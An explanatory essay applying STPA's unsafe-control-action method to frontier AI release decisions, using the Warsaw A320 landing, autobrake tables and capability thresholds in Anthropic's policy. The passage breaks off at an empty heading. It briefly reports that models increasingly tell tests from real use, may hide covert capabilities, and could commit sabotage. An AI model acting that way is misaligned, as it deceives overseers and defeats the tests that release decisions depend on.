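# STPA's unsafe control actions as a checklist for frontier AI release decisions

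## Release decisions and the safety-engineering idea behind STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a safety-engineering method for finding how a system could become unsafe even when no part of it fails. An analyst lists the commands that people and machines give within the system, then asks whether harm could result from giving each command, withholding it, giving it at the wrong time, or keeping it in effect for too long or not long enough. Engineers use the method on aircraft, cars and power plants. The companies that build the most powerful AI models also give commands when they open a model to the public, limit who may use it, or withdraw it. A list of the ways these commands can go wrong might serve as a checklist for those companies.

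### Frontier models and the ways of releasing them

A general-purpose AI model is a program that can perform many kinds of task, such as writing software, analysing images and answering questions in biology. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "frontier AI" for particularly capable general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced of the day, so the systems that qualify change as the technology advances.

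The same authors define model release as making a trained model available for others to use, study, modify or build into their own products. A developer faces a decision before release, because its own staff can use a model inside the company while outsiders have no access. Outside access comes in degrees. The developer may offer the model only through an application such as a chatbot. It may also open a programming interface (API), through which customers' software sends requests to the model, and may let those customers fine-tune the model, or train it further for their own purposes. The developer gives the widest access by publishing the weights, the numerical parameters that turn inputs into outputs, so that anyone can run the model on their own computers. Many developers widen access in stages, opening a model to small groups before large ones.

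How much of a release a developer can reverse depends on how far the release went. While the model runs on computers under its control, the developer can add a filter, close accounts, narrow access or switch the model off. The developer can do none of this for published weights. Bengio and colleagues note that hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters casual users, but anyone with a copy can keep using and sharing it. Users can also remove the safeguards that limit misuse or harmful behaviour, and the developer cannot make them install a fix. A release decision is thus one of a series that runs through a model's life, from internal use to restriction and withdrawal, and publishing the weights is the one step that cannot be undone.

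Developers set out how they will make some of these decisions in safety frameworks, which are published policies for assessing and limiting severe risks from their models. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, the research organisation that had proposed such policies two years earlier. Nine of the twelve contained capability thresholds, which are defined levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice to make a biological weapon, the developer tightens security and restricts or monitors use. The frameworks have since grown longer, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority over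 decisions. The lack of clear authority is the gap closest to STPA's concerns, because a threshold describes only the model and not the person or committee that releases it, or the information and powers they have at the time.

### The Warsaw landing accident

John Thomas, an engineer at MIT, teaches STPA using an air accident. On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904, an Airbus A320 from Frankfurt with 70 people aboard, landed in Warsaw in heavy rain. The tower had warned of windshear, a sudden change of wind, on the approach. The crew flew faster than usual, as their manual advised in such conditions, and tilted the aircraft against the crosswind, so the right wheels touched down first.

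An A320 can slow down on a runway in three ways. Spoilers rise from the wings and destroy their lift, reversers turn the engines' thrust forwards, and the wheels have brakes. Spoilers and reversers can be deadly in flight, so Airbus had locked them with software that checked for signs of a landing. The spoilers would open fully only if each of the two main landing-gear legs carried enough weight to compress its shock absorber, at least 6.3 tonnes, or if the wheels on both legs were turning at more than 72 knots. The reversers depended on the weight condition alone. The brakes had a separate condition that also required spinning wheels. The pilots could not override the lock.

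The Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A320-211 D-AIPN, Tuesday 14 September 1993* records that the right landing gear touched down 770 metres along the runway and the left nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. Until then, according to the *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report*, the left gear was not compressed "to the extent understood by the aircraft computer as the actual landing". The wheel-speed condition was not met either, because the tyres slid on a film of water and did not spin up.

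In *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* (1996), Clive Leyman, who had once been responsible for the A320's landing gear at British Aerospace, estimated that at 149 knots the wings were still carrying 49.5 tonnes of the aircraft's weight and the wheels only 9.3. The braking sequence needed 6.3 tonnes on each of two legs, or 12.6 in total, to start. He calculated that it would have started about four seconds late even with level wings. The spoilers and reversers actually came into action with 1,275 metres of the 2,800-metre runway left, and the wheel brakes took about four seconds more. The aircraft ran off the end at 72 knots and struck an embankment, killing one pilot and one passenger.

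Nothing in the braking system had broken. In *A new approach to software safety using STPA*, Thomas writes that the "SW [software] operated exactly as designed, no failure!" He argues that examining the parts one at a time makes such a flaw very hard to see. A hardware test can confirm that the computer copes with one faulty sensor, and a software test can confirm that the reversers stay shut until several sensors agree. A system could pass both tests and still delay the braking at Warsaw, because the software was designed to keep the reversers shut until the sensors agreed.

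The software was not the only factor in the accident. The Polish investigation named the crew's decisions as the cause and treated the braking logic as something that had affected them. Leyman calculated that the aircraft could have stayed on the runway if one main leg plus the nose wheel had been enough to trigger the braking sequence. It would also have stopped in time if speed and tailwind had been within the limits in the airline's manual (after about 2,225 metres) or if the tyres had gripped the runway (after about 2,350 metres). He thought it unhelpful to single out one item. Michael Höhl and Peter Ladkin found, in a causal analysis described by the University of Bielefeld, that some fundamental factors appeared in the investigators' account of the accident but not in their list of causes. Thomas reports that Airbus later lowered the weight condition from 6.3 tonnes to 2.

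For STPA, how the accident happened matters more than the disagreement over blame. Older methods of hazard analysis divide a system into components, estimate how likely each is to fail, and combine the results. In their handbook, Leveson and Thomas (2018) accept that this works for many electromechanical systems. For example, if damp corrodes a tank until the metal weakens and the tank bursts, an engineer can prevent the accident by interrupting any of those steps. But the approach assumes that components behave the same way together as they do alone. At Warsaw, the lock, the extra speed and the tilted landing each had a sound reason, but together they were dangerous. The handbook gives a harmless example from the car ferries of Washington state. A rental company had fitted its cars with a device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off, to prevent thieves from towing it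 away. On a moving ferry, the devices disabled all of those cars, and the service stopped until tow trucks had cleared the decks.

### Control loops and their vocabulary

Leveson and Thomas describe such systems as loops. In words, the diagram runs:

*controller, with its process model → control action → controlled process → feedback → controller*

A controller is a person, team, organisation or program that gives commands to keep some process within safe limits. Each command it can give is a control action. Feedback is the information the controller receives about the process, and the process model is what the controller believes, rightly or wrongly, about its state. For a program, these beliefs are just values stored in memory.

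The loop must prevent losses and hazards. A loss is any outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable, such as death, damage or mission failure. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions. STPA separates the two because designers control only part of what produces a loss. In Leveson and Thomas's example, engineers at a nuclear plant can prevent a release of radioactive material (the hazard), but they cannot control whether the wind carries it to a city and people die (the loss). "Hazard" has a looser meaning in AI policy, where Bengio and colleagues use it for any event or activity with the potential to cause harm.

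| Term | Landing at Warsaw | Releasing a model (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Two deaths and a destroyed aircraft | Deaths in an attack that a model helped to prepare |
| Hazard | The aircraft slows too little after landing | People can misuse a dangerous ability because the safeguards are too weak |
| Controller | The braking software | The executive or committee that approves releases |
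| Control action | Open the spoilers and reversers | Open the model to the public |
| Controlled process | The aircraft on the runway | The model and its availability to users |
| Feedback | Weight on the legs, speed of the wheels | Test results, reports of misuse |
| Process model | "Still in the air" | What the committee thinks the model can do and how well its safeguards hold |

At Warsaw, the software and the pilots both had wrong process models. The software registered the aircraft as still in flight. The pilots felt the right wheels hit the runway and assumed that both sides were down and braking would begin. Each controller acted reasonably given its own process model. A similar problem arises in AI when test results no longer reflect how a model behaves in use. Bengio and colleagues report that models distinguish tests from real use more often than they did a year earlier, so dangerous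 abilities could go undetected before release.

The braking lock is fairly similar to a capability threshold. Both use a few measurable values to stand in for something nobody can measure directly (whether the aircraft has landed, whether the model is dangerous), and both tie an action to the result. The pilots could not overrule the lock, but a release committee can consider evidence that its thresholds leave out. Whether it does depends on the people involved and on how the process around them works, and STPA examines that kind of process.

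### Where STPA comes from

Nancy Leveson, a professor at MIT, based STPA on STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a general account of how accidents happen that she set out in her 2012 book *Engineering a Safer World*. STAMP treats an accident as a result of inadequate control. Control can become inadequate because of a broken part, missing feedback, a wrong belief, or two sensible commands that conflict. STAMP is a set of assumptions and prescribes no procedure, but two procedures are based on it. Analysts use CAST to explain an accident after it happens and STPA to look for possible accidents in advance. Leveson and Thomas wrote the STPA handbook.

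The method has spread well beyond its origins. Those who commented on the handbook include engineers at Boeing, Embraer, Ford and General Motors, officers of the US Air Force and members of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Thomas (2020), in *Introduction to STPA*, takes his examples from pumps that let hospital patients dose themselves with painkillers, nuclear and chemical plants, trains and missile defence. His diagram of the chemical plant includes a corporate manager, a plant manager and maintenance workers as well as the physical process, so extending the method to a company's release committee is a smaller step than it looks. Bengio and colleagues list STPA among the methods that researchers have applied to AI systems, though they add that not every method will suit every developer.

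In this tradition, "control" covers whatever constrains what a system does. Leveson includes the design of a machine, a maintenance procedure, a regulation, an insurance contract and the culture of a workplace. Writers on AI safety usually use the word more narrowly, for the ability to steer, adjust or halt an AI system itself. They use "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, and "AI control" for research on safeguards meant to hold even if a model works against them. In STPA's sense, a developer can lack control over a model that follows every instruction, for example if nobody on duty has the authority to withdraw it when reports of misuse arrive.

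### What the catalogue might do

An STPA of release decisions would produce a table of unsafe control actions. For each step that a developer or a government can take with a model, the table would list the conditions in which taking the step, withholding it or mistiming it leads to a hazard. How much would such a table help them decide which steps to take?

If the table of unsafe control actions replaced capability thresholds, a committee would check each proposed step against it, and no fixed level of ability would trigger anything. The table alone would then have to define how much dangerous ability is too much. If it were a supplement, the thresholds would stay in force, and the table would add conditions they omit, such as that a safeguard must be working before access widens. The table may also have no place in the release meeting. Engineers would then use it beforehand to work out who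 needs which information and which powers, and the decision would still depend on thresholds and judgement.

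## How STPA identifies unsafe control actions

In STPA's four steps, the analyst sets the purpose of the analysis, maps the control structure, identifies unsafe control actions (UCAs) and works out how each could occur. Leveson and Thomas illustrate the steps with an airliner's wheel brakes, so their example covers the same few seconds after touchdown in which the Warsaw landing went wrong.

### From losses to a list of commands

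To set the purpose, the people with a stake in the system name the losses they want to prevent, such as injury or damage to the aircraft, and the analyst lists the hazards that lead to them. One hazard in the example is that the aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground. This is too general to guide the design of a brake, so Leveson and Thomas divide it into sub-hazards. Four of them matter here, in the handbook's numbering:

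- H-4.1: the aircraft slows too little after landing, while taxiing or when the crew abandons a takeoff.
- H-4.2: the aircraft slows unevenly and turns towards other objects.
- H-4.3: the aircraft slows during takeoff after passing V1, the speed beyond which the crew should no longer abandon the takeoff.
- H-4.6: the aircraft gains too little speed during takeoff.

The STPA Handbook advises against having more than about seven to ten top-level hazards. It also advises against using the word "unsafe" in them, because the hazards define "unsafe" for the rest of the analysis.

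The control structure is a map of who commands what and which information comes back. In the example, a computer called the Brake System Control Unit contains a function, Autobrake, that applies the brakes on landing or when the crew abandons a takeoff. The crew arms Autobrake beforehand, monitors it, and can switch the whole unit off and brake with the pedals. The analyst starts from a controller's responsibilities to find the feedback it needs. Autobrake has to brake on landing, so its process model must include whether the aircraft has landed, which requires a signal such as the weight on the wheels. Drawing the map can itself expose a flaw, such as a controller that gives a command without the feedback it needs to choose well.

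In the third step, the analyst tests every command on the map to find the UCAs. In the fourth, the analyst looks for loss scenarios, which are reasons a controller would give an unsafe command or a safe one would have no effect. Leveson and Thomas list reasons Autobrake might not brake, including wheels sliding on a wet runway and conflicting signals in a crosswind landing, both of which occurred at Warsaw. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) presents the four steps as a sequence, but Leveson and Thomas expect analysts to go back and forth, since a UCA found in the third step may reveal a hazard that the first step left out.

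### The four types and the autobrake table

Leveson and Thomas define a UCA as a control action that leads to a hazard in some specific context, assuming that the surrounding conditions are the worst possible. The word "action" is slightly misleading, because withholding a command counts too. They distinguish four types:

1. The controller does not provide the control action.
2. The controller provides it.
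3. The controller provides it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. The controller stops it too soon or applies it for too long.

Some lists use five labels instead: provided, not provided, too early, too late and wrong duration. The first two are the same in both versions. "Too early" and "too late" cover most of the handbook's timing type, and "wrong duration" covers stopping too soon and continuing too long. The five labels leave out wrong order, so anyone using them has to check for it separately.

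The main autobrake table in the handbook has one command, "Brake", and six UCAs:

| Type | What Autobrake does | Sub-hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | UCA-1: does not brake during the landing roll, although the crew has armed it | H-4.1 |
| Provided | UCA-2: brakes during a normal takeoff | H-4.3, H-4.6 |
| Provided | UCA-5: brakes too weakly during the landing roll | H-4.1 |
| Provided | UCA-6: brakes unevenly during the landing roll | H-4.1, H-4.2 |
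| Wrong time or order | UCA-3: starts to brake too many seconds after touchdown | H-4.1 |
| Wrong duration | UCA-4: stops braking before the aircraft is down to taxi speed | H-4.1 |

In UCA-1, the aircraft runs along the runway without Autobrake slowing it. In UCA-2, Autobrake slows the aircraft during takeoff, when it needs speed, and after V1 there may not be enough runway left to stop. Because the same command is necessary in one context and dangerous in the other, Leveson and Thomas insist that every entry state its context. They point out that if a command were always unsafe, engineers would never have put it in the design.

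UCA-5 and UCA-6 exist because Autobrake commands an amount of braking, not just whether to brake. During a landing roll, braking is the right decision, but the aircraft may still run off the end of the runway if the braking is too weak, or turn off it if one side brakes harder than the other. For any command with such a setting, Leveson and Thomas divide the "provided" type into three subcategories: contexts in which no setting would be safe (as in UCA-2), contexts in which the amount is insufficient or excessive, and contexts in which the direction is wrong. Pilots also select a rate of deceleration when they arm Autobrake, and a rate too high for a slippery runway could make them lose control. Similarly, a developer opening a model to outsiders chooses an access level as well as a date.

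UCA-3 is roughly what happened at Warsaw, where the braking came late. In UCA-4 the braking starts on time but ends too early. Both entries concern timing, and the difference between them depends on how the engineers have built the command. If the brakes stay on for as long as Autobrake keeps sending "Brake", the command has a duration, which can be wrong. If Autobrake instead sends separate "Start Brake" and "Stop Brake" commands, neither has a duration, so the last type does not apply to them. The analyst still finds the problem of stopping too soon, but as a "Stop Brake" command that comes too early.

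An analyst can leave out duration for a discrete command only if the command has an opposite. For example, Leveson and Thomas mark duration as not applicable to the crew's command to power off the brake unit. If the unit stays off for too long, the analyst will find the problem under "power on", as a command that the crew gave too late or not at all. Publishing a model's weights is also a discrete action, but it has no opposite command, so all the risk lies in whether and when to publish.

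Leveson and Thomas treat human controllers the same way they treat software. Their table lists three UCAs for the crew's "power off" command: leaving the unit on when the braking system behaves abnormally, switching it off when the system is working and the wheels need protection from skidding, and switching it off before that protection has finished. Another of their tables covers astronauts on the International Space Station who supervise the arrival of the HTV, an uncrewed Japanese cargo craft. The astronauts can order the craft to abort its approach, a command that exists only for safety. Withholding the command in an emergency is unsafe, but so is giving it when the station lies in the craft's escape path or while the station's arm is holding the craft. By the same logic, an analyst of release decisions would have to look for contexts in which withdrawing a model does harm.

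### How to write an entry

Each UCA has five parts. Leveson and Thomas label them on UCA-2:

| Source | Type | Control action | Context | Link to hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autobrake | provides | the Brake command | during a normal takeoff | H-4.3 |

The order of the parts of a UCA can change. JASA's *UCA(Unsafe Control Action)の識別のコツ* (2025), a practice note for Japanese engineers, presents them as a template to fill in and puts the context first because that reads more naturally in Japanese. In *Developing STPA Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) quotes feedback that the UCA process "works well" while the search for scenarios "feels ad-hoc", along with a request to make the scenarios more like the UCAs.

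Leveson and Thomas give examples of two common mistakes. The first is writing the result where the context should be, as in "Autobrake provides Brake command resulting in a collision". Engineers cannot design against this entry because it does not tell them when braking is wrong. The second is writing a belief as the context, as in "when it incorrectly believes the aircraft is landing". The context has to be the actual situation, which here is a takeoff. A false belief is one possible cause of the UCA and belongs in the loss scenarios. An entry that includes the belief does not cover a controller that brakes during takeoff for some other reason, such as a fault in its program.

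The link to a hazard explains why an entry is in the table. It also tests the list of hazards, because an analyst who finds an obviously dangerous command but no hazard to link it to has probably missed one. The links themselves need checking. The handbook's table links UCA-2 to H-4.6, too little acceleration during takeoff, but the text beside it gives H-4.5, which is a different sub-hazard in the handbook's list.

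### Why a safeguard does not remove an entry

Leveson and Thomas keep UCA-1 in the table even though the aircraft has a second braking system that the crew can work by hand. STPA is a worst-case method, and in the worst case the second system may not work, may not be strong enough or may not suit the situation. They add that nobody would deliberately design Autobrake not to brake on a landing just because the pilots could step in.

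The order of the work is another reason to list UCAs without considering safeguards. Ideally, the analyst lists the UCAs before any safeguards exist, and the engineers use the list to decide which safeguards to build. If the system already exists, they use the list to judge whether its safeguards are good enough. An analyst who deletes an entry because a safeguard covers it assumes that the safeguard is good enough before the engineers have checked.

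A malfunction can also disable the safeguard meant to deal with it. The handbook includes a case from 2013, when two lithium-ion aircraft batteries malfunctioned within two weeks, although their manufacturer had expected cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours. A ventilation system was supposed to draw smoke out of the aircraft by moving valves. But the malfunction also shut down the unit that powered the system, so the valves did not move and the smoke had no effective way out.

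The drawback of worst-case analysis is that the table omits likelihood. Leveson and Thomas deliberately avoid arguing over whether the best or the worst case is more probable. An analyst can rank the entries by the losses they lead to, but a remote possibility of many deaths will then rank above a frequent cause of minor damage. Under worst-case analysis, an entry about opening a dangerous AI model to the public stays in the table even if the model has a filter against misuse, and the filter becomes something to test.

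### Turning entries into constraints

A UCA describes what must not happen. To get a rule that a controller can follow, the analyst inverts it into a controller constraint. In his introductory course, Thomas gives a template for each of the four types, with letters in place of the details. Next to them are the constraints that the handbook derives for Autobrake:

| Type | Template | Constraint on Autobrake |
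|---|---|---|
| Not provided | Shall provide the command when D | Must brake during the landing roll when armed |
| Provided | Shall not provide the command when E | Must not brake during a normal takeoff |
| Wrong time or order | Shall provide the command within F seconds of G | Must start to brake within a set time after touchdown |
| Wrong duration | Shall stop providing the command within H seconds of J | Must not stop braking before the aircraft is down to taxi speed |

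The template's duration constraint covers a command that lasts too long, and the Autobrake constraint covers one that ends too soon. A command with a duration may need both constraints.

Thomas uses the same four templates to write and check procedures for human operators. In one of his examples, the UCA is that a driver does not shift to park before leaving the car, and the constraint is that the driver shall shift to park before leaving. Inverting the UCA is mechanical and adds no knowledge, but it produces a rule that someone can follow or check whether others have followed. A release committee could follow such constraints like any other procedure, provided it can tell when D and E are true.

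### Testing every context

The four types tell an analyst what to ask about a command but not where to look for the contexts. Thomas (2013), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, his doctoral thesis, observed that analysts had been finding them ad hoc and proposed a systematic way. He wrote each unsafe control action as a set of four items:

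(*SC*, *T*, *CA*, *Co*)

*SC* is the source controller, *CA* is the control action, and *Co* is the context. *T* is the type, either "provided" or "not provided". The context is a combination of conditions, each giving one value to a different variable, such as "train motion: stopped". These four elements together count as an unsafe control action only if they can cause a listed hazard.

The analyst derives the variables from the hazards. In Thomas's example, a machine treats tumours with a proton beam, and one hazard is that the beam strikes a part of the patient it should not. Two variables follow directly from this hazard, the area the beam is about to strike and the areas it must avoid. The area it is about to strike depends on the patient's position and the beam's aim, and the patient's position depends on the table's position and how the patient is lying on it. The analyst keeps breaking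 the variables down until they are specific enough for the controller in question.

With the variables in hand, the analyst forms every possible context and tests each one twice, asking whether giving the command would cause a hazard and whether withholding it would. If there are *k* variables with *n*₁, *n*₂, …, *n*ₖ possible values, the number of tests for one command is

2 × *n*₁ × *n*₂ × … × *n*ₖ

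If a command can be given safely in a particular context, the analyst also asks whether giving it too early or too late would be hazardous.

Thomas works through the method with a controller that opens and closes the doors of a train. The hazards are that the doors close on a person, that they open while the train is moving or away from a station, and that people cannot get out in an emergency. With four variables of two values each (the train's motion, its position, whether there is an emergency and whether someone is in the doorway) there are 16 contexts. Many of them give the same answer, so his results for the "open doors" command fit into six rows:

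| Context | Hazard if the controller opens the doors? | Hazard if it does not? |
|---|---|---|
| Moving, no emergency | Yes | No |
| Moving, emergency | Yes | No |
| Stopped, emergency | Only if too late | Yes |
| Stopped away from a platform, no emergency | Yes | No |
| Stopped at a platform, no emergency, doorway clear | No | No |
| Stopped at a platform, no emergency, person in the doorway | No | Yes |

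Several of these answers are judgements. If a fire breaks out on a moving train, opening the doors could injure people and keeping them shut could trap them. Thomas marks opening the doors as hazardous but flags the row as a conflict, and suggests that designers let passengers escape into the next car while the train brakes. If the train has stopped away from a platform with someone caught in the doors, he assumes the doors should stay closed and the crew should be alerted, so that the person does not fall out. The method required him to consider both cases, but he had to look beyond the door controller to deal with them.

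The table also shows what information the controller needs. The controller cannot avoid opening the doors on a moving train unless its process model includes whether the train is moving. Thomas derives the general rule that a controller's process model must include every variable in its hazardous contexts. An analyst can therefore compare those contexts with the information a controller receives to find what is missing, and this would work as well for a committee as for a computer.

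Thomas then converts the answers into requirements. Let *R* mean that the controller is required to give the command in a certain context, *HP* that providing it there causes a hazard, and *HNP* that not providing it does. A safe controller has to satisfy two conditions:

*HP* ⇒ not *R*

*HNP* ⇒ *R*

If *HP* and *HNP* are both true in the same context, no value of *R* can satisfy both conditions. Software can search the tables for such conflicts.

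Thomas found several such conflicts in a nuclear power plant when he analyzed the command to close a valve on the pipe that carries steam away from the steam generator, where water takes up heat from the reactor. Closing the valve contains a leak but also removes a means of cooling the reactor. He used four variables: whether a tube in the steam generator had ruptured, whether the pipe that feeds it with water was leaking, whether the steam pipe was leaking, and whether the plant's other cooling systems were adequate. In seven of the 16 contexts, both closing the valve and leaving it open were hazardous. All seven combined a rupture or leak with inadequate cooling from the other systems. After consulting nuclear engineers and regulators, Thomas reported that earlier safety analyses might not have covered these contexts for this valve, and that current controllers took no account of the other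 cooling systems and might close the valve after any rupture. His method could not determine which hazard to accept. For the study, he and those he consulted agreed to leave the valve open if only the tube had ruptured, which would contaminate part of the plant but keep the reactor cooler, and to close it in the other six contexts. Thomas asked specialists to review those choices.

The method is laborious. Ten variables with two values each require 2,048 tests for a single command, and Thomas calls it a "brute-force" approach. He proposes that software generate all the combinations and that engineers remove the harmless ones. He argues that the engineers never have to add a combination because the generated list contains every hazardous one, which is true as long as no variable has been left out.

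### What "provably complete" covers

Leveson and Thomas call the four types "provably complete" and say there is no other category of unsafe control action. They include no proof with the claim, but Thomas's formal version suggests a short one. In any context, a controller either gives a command or does not, so "provided" and "not provided" cover every case. A command that is given can start at the wrong time, and a continuous one can also end at the wrong time. A command with the wrong amount or direction has still been given, so it falls under "provided".

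The proof is sound, but it needs only the first two types, and the thesis allows *T* only those two values. If braking starts four seconds late, then for those four seconds Autobrake did not provide braking. Thomas knew that some methods include timing in the two broader categories. He kept it separate because, in his experience, analysts prompted with "too early" and "too late" consider more kinds of hazardous control and find more causes of accidents. The four types are logically complete and useful as prompts, but the proof establishes only their completeness. "Applied too long" was added to the list in 2011, after the context tables had revealed hazardous control actions that earlier analyses had missed.

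The wording of "not provided" has also changed. In the thesis, that type included a necessary command that is given but "not followed". The handbook covers commands that fail to take effect under loss scenarios instead. A table of UCAs alone therefore leaves out the case where someone correctly orders a model's withdrawal and nobody carries out the order.

The proof covers the ways a command on the list can be unsafe, and it assumes that the list is right. An analyst who leaves an action off the control structure will never test it. Leveson and Thomas suggest checking that the control structure contains every action the controllers' responsibilities require. They also expect analysts to find some errors while building loss scenarios, such as a command drawn as feedback, but an action missing from the control structure is less likely to be noticed.

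The list of hazards also limits which control actions count as unsafe. In the train example, keeping the doors shut at an ordinary stop is not unsafe, because none of the three hazards concerns passengers who miss their station. Thomas notes that adding inconvenience to the list would make this unsafe. Two analysts could apply the four types correctly to the same train and still produce different tables if they began with different ideas of what counts as a loss.

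Contexts are the hardest part to complete. Thomas concedes that his method, like any other, is not infallible and depends on the user's ability to identify the relevant variables and values. Besides the autobrake table with six UCAs, the handbook has a longer one in an appendix, with 13, that covers the same command from the same controller and uses the same four types. The longer table includes contexts that the shorter one lacks, such as an abandoned takeoff and the moments after takeoff when the brakes should stop the wheels from spinning before they fold into the aircraft. But it has no entry for uneven braking, which is UCA-6 in the shorter table. Leveson and Thomas label the shorter table as partial, so the two tables don't contradict each other, but the differences show that filling in all four columns doesn't guarantee finding every entry.

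Hazards can also arise from two commands that are each safe alone. A UCA has a single source. The analyst may mention another controller's command in the context, but none of the four types reminds the analyst to do so. Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023), in *Defining collaborative control interactions using systems theory*, proposed a framework for extending the analysis to teams, whose members coordinate, shift authority among themselves and help close one another's control loops.

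Finally, a correct entry can still lack the number needed to apply it. In the handbook's autobrake table, braking comes too late if it starts more than "TBD seconds" (to be determined) after touchdown, and the constraint on weak braking forbids anything below a "TBD level". The analysis establishes that a limit is necessary and which hazard it guards against, but engineers still have to calculate the limit from factors such as the aircraft's weight and speed. A UCA about releasing a model to the public when it is too capable of helping with a biological weapon would also leave the limit undefined. Developers have tried to define it with capability thresholds.

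## How capability thresholds govern release, and what they leave undecided

Developers describe their capability thresholds in prose, but the logic is simple enough to write as a control algorithm, like the conditions for deploying the A320's spoilers.

### The threshold rule

For each risk domain *i*, such as biological weapons or cyberattack, let *m*ᵢ be the model's measured ability, *b*ᵢ a safety margin and *T*ᵢ the threshold. Let *S*ᵢ mean that the safeguards for models above the threshold are in place. The developer may release the model if, in every domain,

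*m*ᵢ + *b*ᵢ < *T*ᵢ, or *S*ᵢ is true

If a domain has two thresholds, the developer applies the test to each and requires stronger safeguards for the higher one. The values of *m* and *S* are part of the developer's process model, so either can be wrong.

This example uses invented numbers, on an imaginary scale of ability from 0 to 100, with a margin of 10 in every domain:

| Domain | Measured ability | With margin | Threshold | Safeguards in place? | Result |
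|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 52 | 62 | 70 | No | Passes on ability |
| Cyberattack | 66 | 76 | 70 | Yes | Passes on safeguards |
| AI research | 35 | 45 | 60 | No | Passes on ability |

The model passes in all three domains, so the developer may release it. Now suppose that the testers underestimated its biological ability by 21 points and the true score is 73. The developer still sees 52, and releases a model above the threshold without the safeguards. In general, if testers underestimate an ability by *e*, a model without safeguards passes despite being over the threshold whenever

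*T* − *e* ≤ *m* < *T* − *b*

In the example, this happens for any measured score of at least 49 but below 60. The range vanishes if the margin is at least as large as the error, but the developer does not know the error, and a wide margin can require unnecessary safeguards. With a margin of 21, the developer would have to add safeguards to a harmless model that truly scored 50.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, used a margin of this kind, a sixfold buffer in scale between current models and a threshold. A year later, Anthropic reported that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. Some tests had also omitted basic ways to draw out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason in writing or keeping the best of several answers. The company thought these lapses posed little risk. According to the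 changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the next version replaced the fixed buffer with informal estimates.

Tests sometimes cannot put an upper bound on a model's abilities. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish one. In such a case *m* is only a minimum, and no fixed margin makes the comparison with *T* safe. METR had to use other evidence, some of it from Anthropic, to judge that the model could probably not automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. A model might also hide what it can do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among the limitations of its analysis that models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes.

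A developer can also be wrong about *S*. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs, to stop people from getting help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how these classifiers did not run on some contractors' traffic from May 2025 to April 2026, a gap the company disclosed in its August report. Anyone applying the rule in those months would have counted the safeguards as in place.

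### Anthropic's policy since February 2026

Anthropic built its original policy on if-then commitments. If a model exceeded a certain level of ability, the company would introduce a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, says the company also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

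The company rewrote the policy in February 2026 and has amended it four times since. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version on 2 December. It keeps capability thresholds but pairs each with two sets of measures, one for Anthropic and one for the whole industry:

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for all frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
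| Known types of chemical or biological weapon: the model significantly helps people with basic technical training | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers, access controls and security measures | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons: the model can replace scarce, world-leading experts | Extend those protections to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response | Make the same argument for well-resourced teams |
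| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings: systems have enough access and ability to commit serious sabotage | Report on abilities, behaviour and monitoring | Make a strong argument that the systems will not carry out sabotage that raises the odds of a global catastrophe |
| Automated research: AI can replace top research teams or dramatically speed up their work | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical AI development, assess alignment and publish externally reviewed reports | Make the argument even for teams backed by leading states and for malicious insiders |

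Anthropic expects to carry out its own plan whatever other companies do. It aims to advance the industry-wide recommendations but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". For known weapons, it expects to meet both standards continuously. For automated research, where the stakes are highest, it makes no guarantee about how safe the models will be.

The main reason it gives is a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others released models with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not yet happened. In its announcement of the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) added that American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth, and that one company could not meet the highest safety levels alone. For example, the research institute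 RAND describes its strictest standard for protecting model weights, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher levels loosely enough to comply easily, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment if necessary, but only in two situations, both involving a model that has crossed the automated research threshold. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety, and it cannot yet match them.

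Neither situation covers a close race in which at least one competitor has weak safeguards, the case that worries Anthropic most. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether either situation applies. It remains free to pause anyway and says it would "strongly consider" doing so, but outsiders have little basis for predicting whether it will. Competition is a fair reason not to promise an unconditional pause, but it is also a reason to expect few voluntary pauses.

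### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the Astra case

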